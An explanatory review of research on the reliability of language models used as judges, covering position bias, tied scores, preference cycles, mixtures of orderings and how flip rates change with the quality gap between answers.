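A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still reverse its verdict when the answers swap places. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever flipped in Ayyagari's re-runs, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred the second position when comparing summaries. Haiku's verdicts in the two orders did not agree on a winner for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and the first summary in both orders for only one.

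Agreement between repeat runs can exceed 0.95 even in a judge with severe position bias, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the "consistency-bias paradox". This happens because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every run as long as the order of the answers stays the same.

Order effects are often larger than run-to-run variation. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose a winner in both orders for 1,200 pairs. Swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts, the lowest rate of the four, and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, the highest. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, judges kept their verdict after a swap in an average of 64.8% of comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3%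 of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B.

Random noise alone can't produce that last figure. Suppose the order made no difference, and the judge drew both verdicts independently from the same probabilities. The verdicts would then disagree at most half the time if the judge had to pick a winner, and at most two-thirds of the time if it could also declare a tie. The order must therefore have affected Llama-3-8B's verdicts.

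*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the two influences with some simple arithmetic. It records each verdict as a number from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If the judge prefers an answer by q points and the first position by b points, its verdicts in the two orders are

v₁ = q + b and v₂ = −q + b,

so q = (v₁ − v₂)/2 and b = (v₁ + v₂)/2.

A judge that rates whichever answer comes first as slightly better in both orders has v₁ = v₂ = 1, which gives q = 0 and b = 1. It prefers the first position but neither answer. With v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 0, both q and b are 1. Using both orders cancels the position preference, but repeating a single order does not. The method assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and it can mislead when a verdict is at the end of the scale.

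The wording of the instructions also matters, though its effect is harder to isolate. Yagubyan gave both judges a second set of instructions on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The new instructions were supposed to mean the same thing, but they also asked the judge to think step by step, which may change how it evaluates the answers. Chance probably contributed too, because when a judge is evenly split between two answers, two sets of 20 runs will often produce different majorities under identical instructions.

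### Ties that come from the scoring method

When a judge scores each answer separately, two answers with equal scores may not be equally good. Landesberg (2026) tested this with GPT-5 in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. Best-of-N, a common use of judges, means generating several answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave both answers the same score in about 60% of 7,000 pairs.

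Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both answers together and asked it to pick one or declare a tie. It declared a tie in only 3.9% of these comparisons. When scoring the answers separately, GPT-5 had given equal scores on 3,662 of the pairs where the reference labels favoured one answer. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy on them was 78.5%.

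Guessing would have given an accuracy of about 50%. A judge that recognized the better answer in 57% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would reach 78.5%, so GPT-5 seems to have been able to detect a difference in more than half of these ties. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference labels were close together and 94.1% when they were far apart. Some answers with equal scores therefore differed widely in quality, and the scoring method caused their ties.

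GPT-5 left most of the scale unused, so the number of available scores wasn't the only problem. Direct comparison also gave it more information, because it could check one answer against the other. But direct comparison doesn't always lead to better choices. In a stricter test that used four answers per question and accounted for the extra comparisons, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring.

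Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested the scale more directly by having twelve judges score answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0.7. Individual scores matched the judge's most frequent score for that answer only about 40–80% of the time, depending on the judge. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale.

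A scale of 1 to 10 produced fewer ties than a scale of 1 to 5. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the share of pairs with equal scores fell from 42.5% to 27.1%. The share in which the model scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher rose by 11.1 percentage points, and the share in which it scored that answer lower rose by 4.3. About 72% of the net reduction in ties went to the answer GPT-4 preferred, so the finer scale revealed real information along with some new mistakes.

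The judge's token probabilities contain information that its single score leaves out. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives another answer a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the average scores are 8.4 and 8.1. Girrbach and colleagues found that such averages matched or beat ordinary scores on a 10-point scale, improving average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points.

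These results complicate a finding in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. When its judges scored the answers in 29 pairs separately on a scale of 1 to 10, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet in direct comparisons, the same judges often picked a winner consistently. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. But the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the scores may have understated real differences. Without reference labels for the 29 pairs, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

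### Weaker and stronger judges

If flips reflect a lack of competence, better judges should separate answers that weaker judges confuse. Landesberg compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 questions, measuring how well their scores correlated with the reference labels among answers to the same question. The correlation was 0.70 for GPT-5.2, 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B. The judges saw the same answers, so how close the answers were can't explain why some judges did better than others.

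A judge is also more likely to be wrong when it wavers between two answers. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, averaged a judge's probability of choosing A over both orders and treated averages near one half as uncertain. This measure usually predicted whether a verdict would match the human label better than the judge's confidence in a single order did. They then used it to decide which verdicts to accept, aiming for at most 10% errors, and 9.7–9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. The error view predicts this link, but so does the near-equality view, because verdicts on close pairs are more likely both to be wrong and to flip.

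More capable models also tend to have fewer cycles in their preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have cycles in a smaller share of triples of outcomes, and the largest models had them in less than 1%. Coin tosses would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on three pairs are cycles.

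*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend when 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, mostly from Quora, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. But the order of the two options varied at random, and the researchers counted cycles from the raw choices. A model that always picked the first option would therefore have produced as many cycles as one that chose at random.

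Wang, Lobanova and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models with a strong position bias, meaning those that would choose one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. On the questions, the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60 across 14 models, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant (−0.43, p = 0.13). On a second set of choices, between professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark, the correlation was only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore be a decline in position bias.

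They nevertheless consider the results for all models more representative, because they regard a model with cycles as incoherent whatever the cause. The cause still matters to anyone who uses a model as a judge, because averaging over both orders would remove a cycle that comes from position bias but not one that comes from the judge's actual preferences.

Position bias doesn't seem to fall steadily with capability either. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, models that reasoned before choosing had smaller biases on average than those that didn't, but *The Format is the Filter* found no consistent relation between capability and position bias among its three judges.

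The two studies of cycles are also only indirect evidence of error. They measured which outcomes or tasks the models preferred, and such choices have no correct answer. A decline in cycles shows that a model's choices are more consistent with one another, but the model may not judge the quality of answers any more accurately.

### Why a raw flip rate doesn't measure incompetence

Proponents of the near-equality view can reply to the repeat-run studies that verdicts on closely matched pairs should flip. A Bradley–Terry judge that never guesses picks the worse answer in 38% of runs when the quality gap is 0.5 and in 5% when the gap is 3, although its competence is the same in both cases. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and describes the experiment as a stress test, so the 13.6% rate partly reflects that choice. Brocai and Becker make the same objection to raw measures of inconsistency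 in general.

Comparing judges on the same pairs avoids this problem, since the answers can't account for a difference between the judges. Even then, the judge that flips least isn't necessarily the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the lowest flip rate in Ayyagari's experiment, but a judge with a strong position bias also flips rarely when the order of the answers never changes.

The near-equality view can also explain some order effects. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model can express indifference by always choosing "A" when it has to pick one option. In their example, GPT-4o chose whichever option came first when offered 3,000 dollars or a car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, and the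 car in both orders when they lowered it to 1,000.

They also found that averaging over both orders made the models' other choices easier to predict from a single scale. But a fixed bonus for the first option, like the one that produced ties in the earlier example, would explain both results, since averaging would largely cancel it. The evidence therefore shows that position matters most when options are close, but not that the model treats them as equal.

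How close two options must be for a swap to reverse the verdict depends on the size of the judge's position bias. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues estimated position biases on the GDPval tasks in Elo points, which can be converted into odds. GPT-5.4's bias of 78 points would give its favoured position odds of about 1.6 to 1 between equally attractive tasks. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. A reversal by GPT-5.4 after a swap therefore suggests that the two options were fairly close. A reversal by Llama 3.3 70B could happen even with a gap of more than 5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, at which an unbiased judge would choose the better option more than 99% of the time.

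## The view that the judge holds cyclic preferences or several orderings

The judge's preferences may be cyclic, or it may draw on several orderings that only look like a cycle when averaged. On the near-equality and error views, by contrast, the judge has a single ranking of the answers and follows it imperfectly.

A judge with cyclic preferences doesn't have to flip, because it could pick A over B, B over C and C over A every time. If it does flip on a pair, something else, such as noise, must be responsible. A judge with several rankings can flip on any pair that those rankings order differently, without making a mistake.

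### Small differences that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles in people's choices among five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

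Tversky showed the chances of winning as sectors of a disc, without numbers, which made them harder to compare than the prizes. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and pick the larger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in chances between a and e would be too large to ignore, so they would pick e over a, completing a cycle.

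Eighteen students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices tended towards this pattern. Each compared every pair 20 times over five weeks. For six of the eight, the majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. One student picked the larger prize in 75–85% of the choices between neighbours but picked a over e only 15% of the time. Another explained afterwards that he had chosen by the prize when two gambles were similar and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

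The rule Tversky described adds a second attribute to Luce's threshold. The chooser uses the second attribute to decide between options that Luce's rule would treat as tied, which makes cycles possible.

An AI judge could easily follow such a rule. Suppose its instructions are to prefer the more accurate answer, or the clearer one if the two are about equally accurate. The judge treats a 1-point gap in accuracy as "about equal".

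| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

A beats B and B beats C on clarity, because each pair is only 1 point apart in accuracy. But C is 2 points more accurate than A, so C beats A on accuracy. The judge has applied a reasonable instruction correctly every time, yet its verdicts form a cycle. If a developer compares two of these answers and then compares the winner with the third, the answer left out of the first round always wins.

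Cycles can arise even if the judge counts every difference. Suppose it counts clarity point for point but cubes differences in accuracy, because it forgives small inaccuracies and penalizes large ones heavily. If A is two points clearer than B but one point less accurate, and B differs from C in the same way, then A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 8 to 4. Tversky proved that a chooser who compares options attribute by attribute, with three or more attributes, is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. With two attributes, the chooser must treat differences on both in the same way, apart from a change of units.

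A judge that gives each answer a fixed score and picks the higher one can't have cyclic preferences, whatever attributes go into the score. Tversky's argument therefore applies to judges that compare answers directly, especially those instructed to work through a list of criteria.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* provides some evidence that AI judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, which it calls "situational preference". In its experiment, a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair of answers to that question. This reduced inconsistency after a swap by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking by 11.0%. Shifting criteria may therefore explain part of the inconsistency, but most of it remained. Some of the improvement may also have come from the extra reasoning of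 writing the criteria. Fixed criteria don't rule out Tversky's cycles either, since the judge in the example above applies the same rule to all three pairs.

### Rankings that take turns

The case for several rankings goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every voter has a consistent ranking. The majority of a single judge's verdicts can form the same cycle if it gives most weight to accuracy on a third of its runs, to clarity on another third and to brevity on the rest, and each criterion produces a different ranking.

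| Ranking on a third of runs | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A wins | B wins | A wins |
| B, C, A | B wins | B wins | C wins |
| C, A, B | A wins | C wins | C wins |
| Share of all runs | A wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | C wins 2/3 |

Each answer beats the next in two-thirds of runs, even though the judge follows a transitive ranking in every run. Two runs on the same pair pick different winners 44% of the time.

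If every run follows a transitive ranking, three answers can form a cycle in which each beats the next in at most two-thirds of runs. At that rate, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 equals 1, the maximum the triangle inequality allows. If each answer beat the next in 80% of runs, no set of transitive rankings could explain the result.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate the point with an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week. She always picks whichever of two meeting places is closer to where she has been teaching. Because she teaches in a different building each day, her choices over the term reproduce Condorcet's cycle. She has followed one sensible rule throughout, although the student questions her rationality.

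They argue that Tversky's students may have been doing something similar. The student who picked a over e only 15% of the time usually chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but made the opposite choice 25%, 15%, 20% and 15% of the time. A transitive ranking can put e above a only if it reverses at least one of these neighbouring pairs. If the student drew on several transitive rankings, e could therefore beat a at most 75% of the time, and a should have won at least five of the 20 choices. It won three, and sampling error could easily explain the difference.

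When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all eight students, only one violated a mixture of orderings by a statistically significant margin. That student's choices between neighbouring gambles implied that a should beat e at least half the time, but a won only 25% of the time. They repeated the experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 students whom they hadn't selected in advance. Only 2 of the 54 sets of choices violated a mixture significantly, and both came from the same student. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about that many violations by chance.

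Regenwetter and colleagues report that a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky's conclusion, but object that it didn't include mixtures among the models it compared. Their own results don't show that people have several rankings, because a single ranking with noise can also satisfy the triangle inequality.

The same limitation affects a study by Song and colleagues, who gave Tversky's gambles and two newer sets to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They tested weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of orderings against an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 tests clearly favoured the unrestricted model. All 11 involved versions that Meta tuned for chat or following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Cyclic preferences thus seem to have been rare in these older models.

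The mixture was the best-supported explanation in most cases, but this is weak evidence that the models had several rankings. With five gambles, a mixture allows only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities, compared with 12% for weak stochastic transitivity, and the method favours the stricter explanation when both fit. Pure guessing would also favour the mixture, because choice probabilities of 50% are well within its limits, whereas small sampling errors around 50% easily produce cycles in the majority choices. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which measured how often AI judges' verdicts form three-answer cycles, also notes that such cycles are common among nearly equal options.

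### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues looked for several orderings more directly, using newer models. They had seven open-weight language models compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from an online experiment called the Moral Machine
- which of two US cities has the larger population
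- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

The models received each pair in both orders and under four prompts, several times each. Two of the prompts assigned a role, such as professional comedian. Each option had a random letter as its label, so a bias toward a particular letter couldn't consistently help one item.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one score per item could explain the choices. They ranked the items by their average win rate against all the others. For each triple A, B, C in that order, they measured how far P(A,C) fell below the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C), counting zero if it didn't. For example, if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 0.90 and P(A,C) is 0.60, the shortfall is 0.30. Strong stochastic transitivity rules out any such shortfall. They called the average shortfall over all triples the deficit.

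Sampling error creates some deficit even when a single score explains everything, so they needed a baseline. They fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. The curve could take any shape as long as a wider gap never reduced the chance of choosing the item with the higher win rate. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, with as many comparisons per pair as in the real data. They used win rates in place of the unknown scores, an approximation they justify for scores that are fairly close together.

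The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. In the Moral Machine dilemmas, for instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Mixing different prompts or orders could have created such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The deficit still exceeded the baseline significantly in all 27 reported combinations of model and task. In the median condition, the excess was a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations but 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. These results are strong evidence against a single score with equal, independent noise, although a single ordering with more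 noise on some pairs than on others could also produce a deficit.

### Counting the orderings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that allows several orderings. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with guessing:

P(A,B) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(r_A,k − r_B,k)].

For each comparison, the language model uses ordering k with probability πₖ. Each ordering has its own scores and guessing rate, so choices that follow it can also be noisy. The fitting procedure allowed up to five orderings but favoured solutions with few.

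They summarized the results with an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ), which gives less weight to orderings that the model rarely uses. Two equally common orderings count as 2, but two orderings split 90–10 count as only 1.38. The table gives their estimates, with an asterisk marking those that are unreliable because the fit failed their convergence checks.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
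|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

For comparison, people's votes on the moral dilemmas gave an effective number of 2.57. The most common human ordering, with a weight of 59%, spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. A second, with 26%, spared doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4's single ordering resembled the most common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's two orderings were harder to interpret. One spared pregnant women but sacrificed children in strollers.

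A model with more orderings has more freedom to fit the data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested it on choices it hadn't seen. They set aside all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing choices, then did the same for each remaining fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as the Bradley–Terry model with or without guessing. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

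They say the results on jokes and populations are weak because the fits there have close to one ordering. But for four of the seven models, their estimated number of orderings for city populations is between 2.18 and 4.86. Extra orderings that barely improve predictions may reflect quirks of the sample.

### Plural values or inconsistent shortcuts

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles a "parliament of thoughts". Its training text comes from millions of authors with conflicting values, and the people who rate its answers may apply different standards. Each ordering might then represent a coherent point of view.

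If plural values produced the several orderings, models should show more orderings on questions of taste and morality than on questions of fact. But the average estimate is 2.4 across the moral dilemmas and jokes, and 2.3 across the city populations and half-lives. Jokes have the lowest average of the four tasks, at 2.0. Plural values also can't explain why Qwen 2.5 has an effective number of 4.48 orderings on half-lives, since half-lives don't depend on anyone's values.

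Inconsistent shortcuts are a better explanation for the factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 3rd in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one. An AI model might judge a city by its fame on some runs and by a half-remembered figure on others. Chawla and colleagues accept that these results reflect "structured confusion", or persistent errors about particular items, and reserve the pluralist interpretation for questions of value. But the fitted model describes both cases in the same way, so it can't show whether an AI judge with three orderings has three standards of quality or is making three different mistakes.

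A single ordering isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge either. OLMo 3 has an effective number of 1.00 on half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge settle on one uninformative ranking.

A more serious problem is that the mixture found only one ordering in those same OLMo choices on half-lives, even though their excess deficit, 0.077, was one of the largest in the study. A single Bradley–Terry ordering with guessing always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the fitted model can't explain the violations. The same is true of all eight combinations with an effective number of 1.00. Something other than several orderings must cause the violations in those cases, and it might also contribute to the violations elsewhere.

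The exact numbers are also uncertain. Four of the 28 fits converged poorly. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas and OLMo 3's 4.86 on populations are close to the maximum of five, so the limit may have determined these estimates. When Chawla and colleagues generated artificial data from known orderings, the method recovered a single ordering almost perfectly but was less accurate with five, particularly for the less common ones. It was also less accurate when the orderings were similar and numerous, or when guessing dominated.

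Differences between prompts may also have inflated the counts of orderings, because the mixture was fitted to the pooled choices. If the comedian prompt produced one ranking of the jokes and the plain prompt another, the mixture could include both as separate orderings. The separate tests for each prompt and order show that these differences can't explain all the violations. Wasson and colleagues analysed each set of moral choices separately and found that only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of orderings.

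Researchers can't tell which orderings a model uses, even when the fit is good. Each run contains only one comparison, so they never observe a complete ranking, and different mixtures of orderings can produce the same choice probabilities. For example, splitting the runs evenly between the ordering A, B, C and its reverse gives 50% on every pair, and so does splitting them evenly between B, A, C and its reverse. The fitted orderings therefore depend partly on the assumption that each one follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

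The results also can't show whether the judge holds several orderings or has cyclic preferences of the kind Tversky described. Chawla and colleagues mention comparisons on several attributes as another possible source of apparent cycles, but the only alternative they fitted was the mixture, which can't represent a sharp cycle. A fair test would fit a model of attribute-by-attribute comparison to the same choices and check whether it predicts them better than the mixture does.

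Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several orderings, and say they make no claim about the mechanism. They acknowledge that no evidence beyond the choices yet confirms the orderings, and suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. Of the four tasks, comparing jokes is the most relevant to AI judges because the model has to choose the better of two texts. On that task, five of the seven models appeared to have more than one ordering, but a mixture of orderings predicted unseen choices little or no better than a single ordering did.

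## Do verdicts settle as the quality gap grows?

Plotting how often a judge flips its verdict against the quality gap between the answers tests two explanations for the flips. If the judge flips because the answers are nearly equal in quality, flips should become rare once one answer is clearly better. If the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones, it should flip about as often when the gap is wide as when it is narrow.

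The table shows the curves that four simple judges would produce. Each judge compares a pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The quality gap is measured on the Bradley–Terry scale. The first judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The second does too, except that it guesses in 20% of runs. The third adds 2 points to whichever answer it sees first, and the fourth always guesses.

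| Quality gap | Noisy judge | Guesses in 20% of runs | Adds 2 points to the first answer | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 43% | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 21% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% | 27% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 19% | 5% | 50% |

The noisy judge's flip rate falls toward zero as the quality gap grows, while the pure guesser's stays the same. The rate for the judge that guesses in 20% of runs levels off at 18%. The judge with a position bias flips more than the pure guesser on close pairs, but hardly at all at a gap of 5. The flip rate on close pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can recognize quality. It is more useful to know how far the rate falls and whether it stops short of zero.

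A judge with several orderings could produce either kind of curve. If its orderings agree when the quality gap is wide, it will flip less and less as the gap grows. But if one ordering ranks by accuracy and another by brevity, the judge will keep flipping between a long, accurate answer and a short, wrong one, however far apart people rate them. Flips that persist at wide gaps are evidence that the answers' near-equality isn't the cause, but they don't prove that the judge is guessing.

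### Close and distant competitors

The simplest way to control the quality gap is to choose which models write the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* did this with 650 questions. For the easy set, six models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Llama 3.2 1B each wrote one answer per question. For the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. Thirteen judges then compared every pair in both orders, with ties allowed.

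On average, the judges' two verdicts were inconsistent for 15% of the easy pairs and 41% of the hard ones. Every judge was inconsistent more often on the hard set. The rate rose from 7.2% to 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 22.1% to 57.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the results are split by subject, the only exception is Claude 3 Haiku on mathematics, where the rate fell from 36.7% to 29.2%.

These results fit the near-equality view, but answers by different models differ in length and style as well as quality. A judge that always chose the longer answer would probably be steadier on the easy set too. The easy set also includes models of similar quality, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its flip rates don't reflect wide quality gaps alone.

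Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied the quality gap in a similar way but looked for contradictions among three answers instead of flips. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged chatbots' answers to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval test set. The most widely spaced group of three chatbots had win rates of 51.3%, 26.5% and 14.7% on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and the closest group had rates of 26.5%, 25.6% and 22.1%. The table gives the share of prompts on which each judge's verdicts were non-transitive.

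| The three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| First far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| First two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

Both judges are several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models, but the contrast between them is still useful. GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself about twice as often when the chatbots were close in quality, as the near-equality view predicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo contradicted itself about equally often in every group, at a rate close to the 25% of cycles that coin tosses would produce.

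However, Xu and colleagues counted more than cycles as non-transitive. They averaged each judge's probability of choosing an answer over both orders and recorded a tie if the result was between 0.475 and 0.525. Since each pair can end in a win, tie or loss, three answers have 27 possible sets of verdicts. Of these, 14 are non-transitive, mostly because of ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. A judge that chose among the three outcomes at random would violate transitivity 52% of the time. A judge that declared a tie on a random 92% of pairs, and picked the winner of the rest at random, would do so about 21% of the time, because one win and two ties count as a violation.

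GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been more like this last judge. Its position bias was so strong that averaging over both orders left its preferences clustered tightly around 0.5, which produced many ties. It may therefore resemble a coin-tosser only because of how Xu and colleagues defined a tie.

When Xu and colleagues removed the tie range, GPT-3.5-Turbo's transitivity violations fell to between 0.25% and 1.99%, far below the 25% expected from coin tosses. They suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided these nearly balanced cases. Such biases would make a judge's verdicts consistent even if it couldn't recognize quality.

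GPT-4-Turbo's violations also fell, to 0.25% (2 prompts) for the widely spaced chatbots and 2.86% (23 prompts) for the close ones. The close chatbots still produced more violations, but the counts are now small.

The effect of order is better evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the answers apart. For more than 96% of prompts, swapping the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences. Order also mattered for GPT-4-Turbo when the chatbots were close in quality. Of its 68 violations in that group, 67 came from the 588 prompts where a swap reversed at least one preference. Only one came from the 217 prompts where all three preferences were stable, so there is little sign that GPT-4-Turbo had stable preferences that formed a cycle.

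### Pairs sorted by human ratings

A chatbot's win rate is only a rough guide to the quality of any one answer, since a weak chatbot sometimes gives the better reply. Brocai and Becker avoided this problem by using school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Six small AI judges compared each pair of texts in both orders, and the table shows how often their verdicts changed when the order was reversed. For the school texts, it compares the quarter of pairs whose teacher ratings were closest to the quarter whose ratings were furthest apart. For the essays, it groups pairs by the difference in their grades.

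| Judge | School texts, narrowest gaps | School texts, widest gaps | Essays, same grade | Essays, one grade apart | Essays, two or more grades apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 27% | 16% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 68% | 47% |
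| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 19% | 5% |

On both collections, every judge flipped less often as the quality gap grew. On the school texts, the flip rates of three of the six judges fell to 3–4% at the widest gaps, so closeness in quality can explain most of their flips. The two GPT-5.4 models still flipped on about 15% of essay pairs that were at least two grades apart.

Brocai and Becker argue that a flip on a wide gap should count more heavily against a judge, and the Bradley–Terry model shows by how much. If the better answer is ahead by Δ, the expected verdict is more likely than the opposite one by a factor of

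σ(Δ) / σ(−Δ) = e^Δ.

Reversing the verdict therefore lowers its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, by |Δ|. At a gap of 0.1, the expected verdict is only 1.1 times as likely as its opposite, so a flip barely lowers the log-likelihood. At a gap of 3, the expected verdict is 20 times as likely, so a flip is strong evidence of error, but a raw flip rate counts both flips equally.

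They illustrated the consequences with simulated judges that each agreed with a simulated human on 60% of pairs but made their mistakes at different quality gaps. Judges that made more of their mistakes on pairs with wide gaps produced overall rankings that were further from the true one.

The six real judges showed a similar pattern. Judges that were more consistent on the pairs with the widest quality gaps also ranked the texts more like humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.897. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.559, which was not statistically significant.

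These correlations come from only 12 data points (six judges on two collections), so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But the 0.559 correlation depends heavily on Gemma 3 4B, which was by far the least consistent judge and had some of the least accurate rankings. Without it, the published figures give correlations of about 0.85 for the widest gaps and 0.25 for all pairs.

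A flip rate can be a misleading measure of how well a judge ranks texts. Gemma 3 4B reversed 78% of its verdicts on the school texts, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.676 with the teachers'. GPT-5.4 nano reversed only 22% and did little better, at 0.691. Gemma behaved like the judge in the first table that adds points to the first answer, but with a larger bonus. Its verdicts were stable only when the quality gap was wide enough to overcome the bonus, and those verdicts were informative. Each text was also compared many times, so a modest share of stable wins and losses was enough to place it roughly in the ranking, although the texts in the middle remained hard to separate.

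Gemma's flip rate fell from 91% to 54% at the widest quality gaps, which shows that the judge was responding to quality, even though 54% alone would look like guessing.

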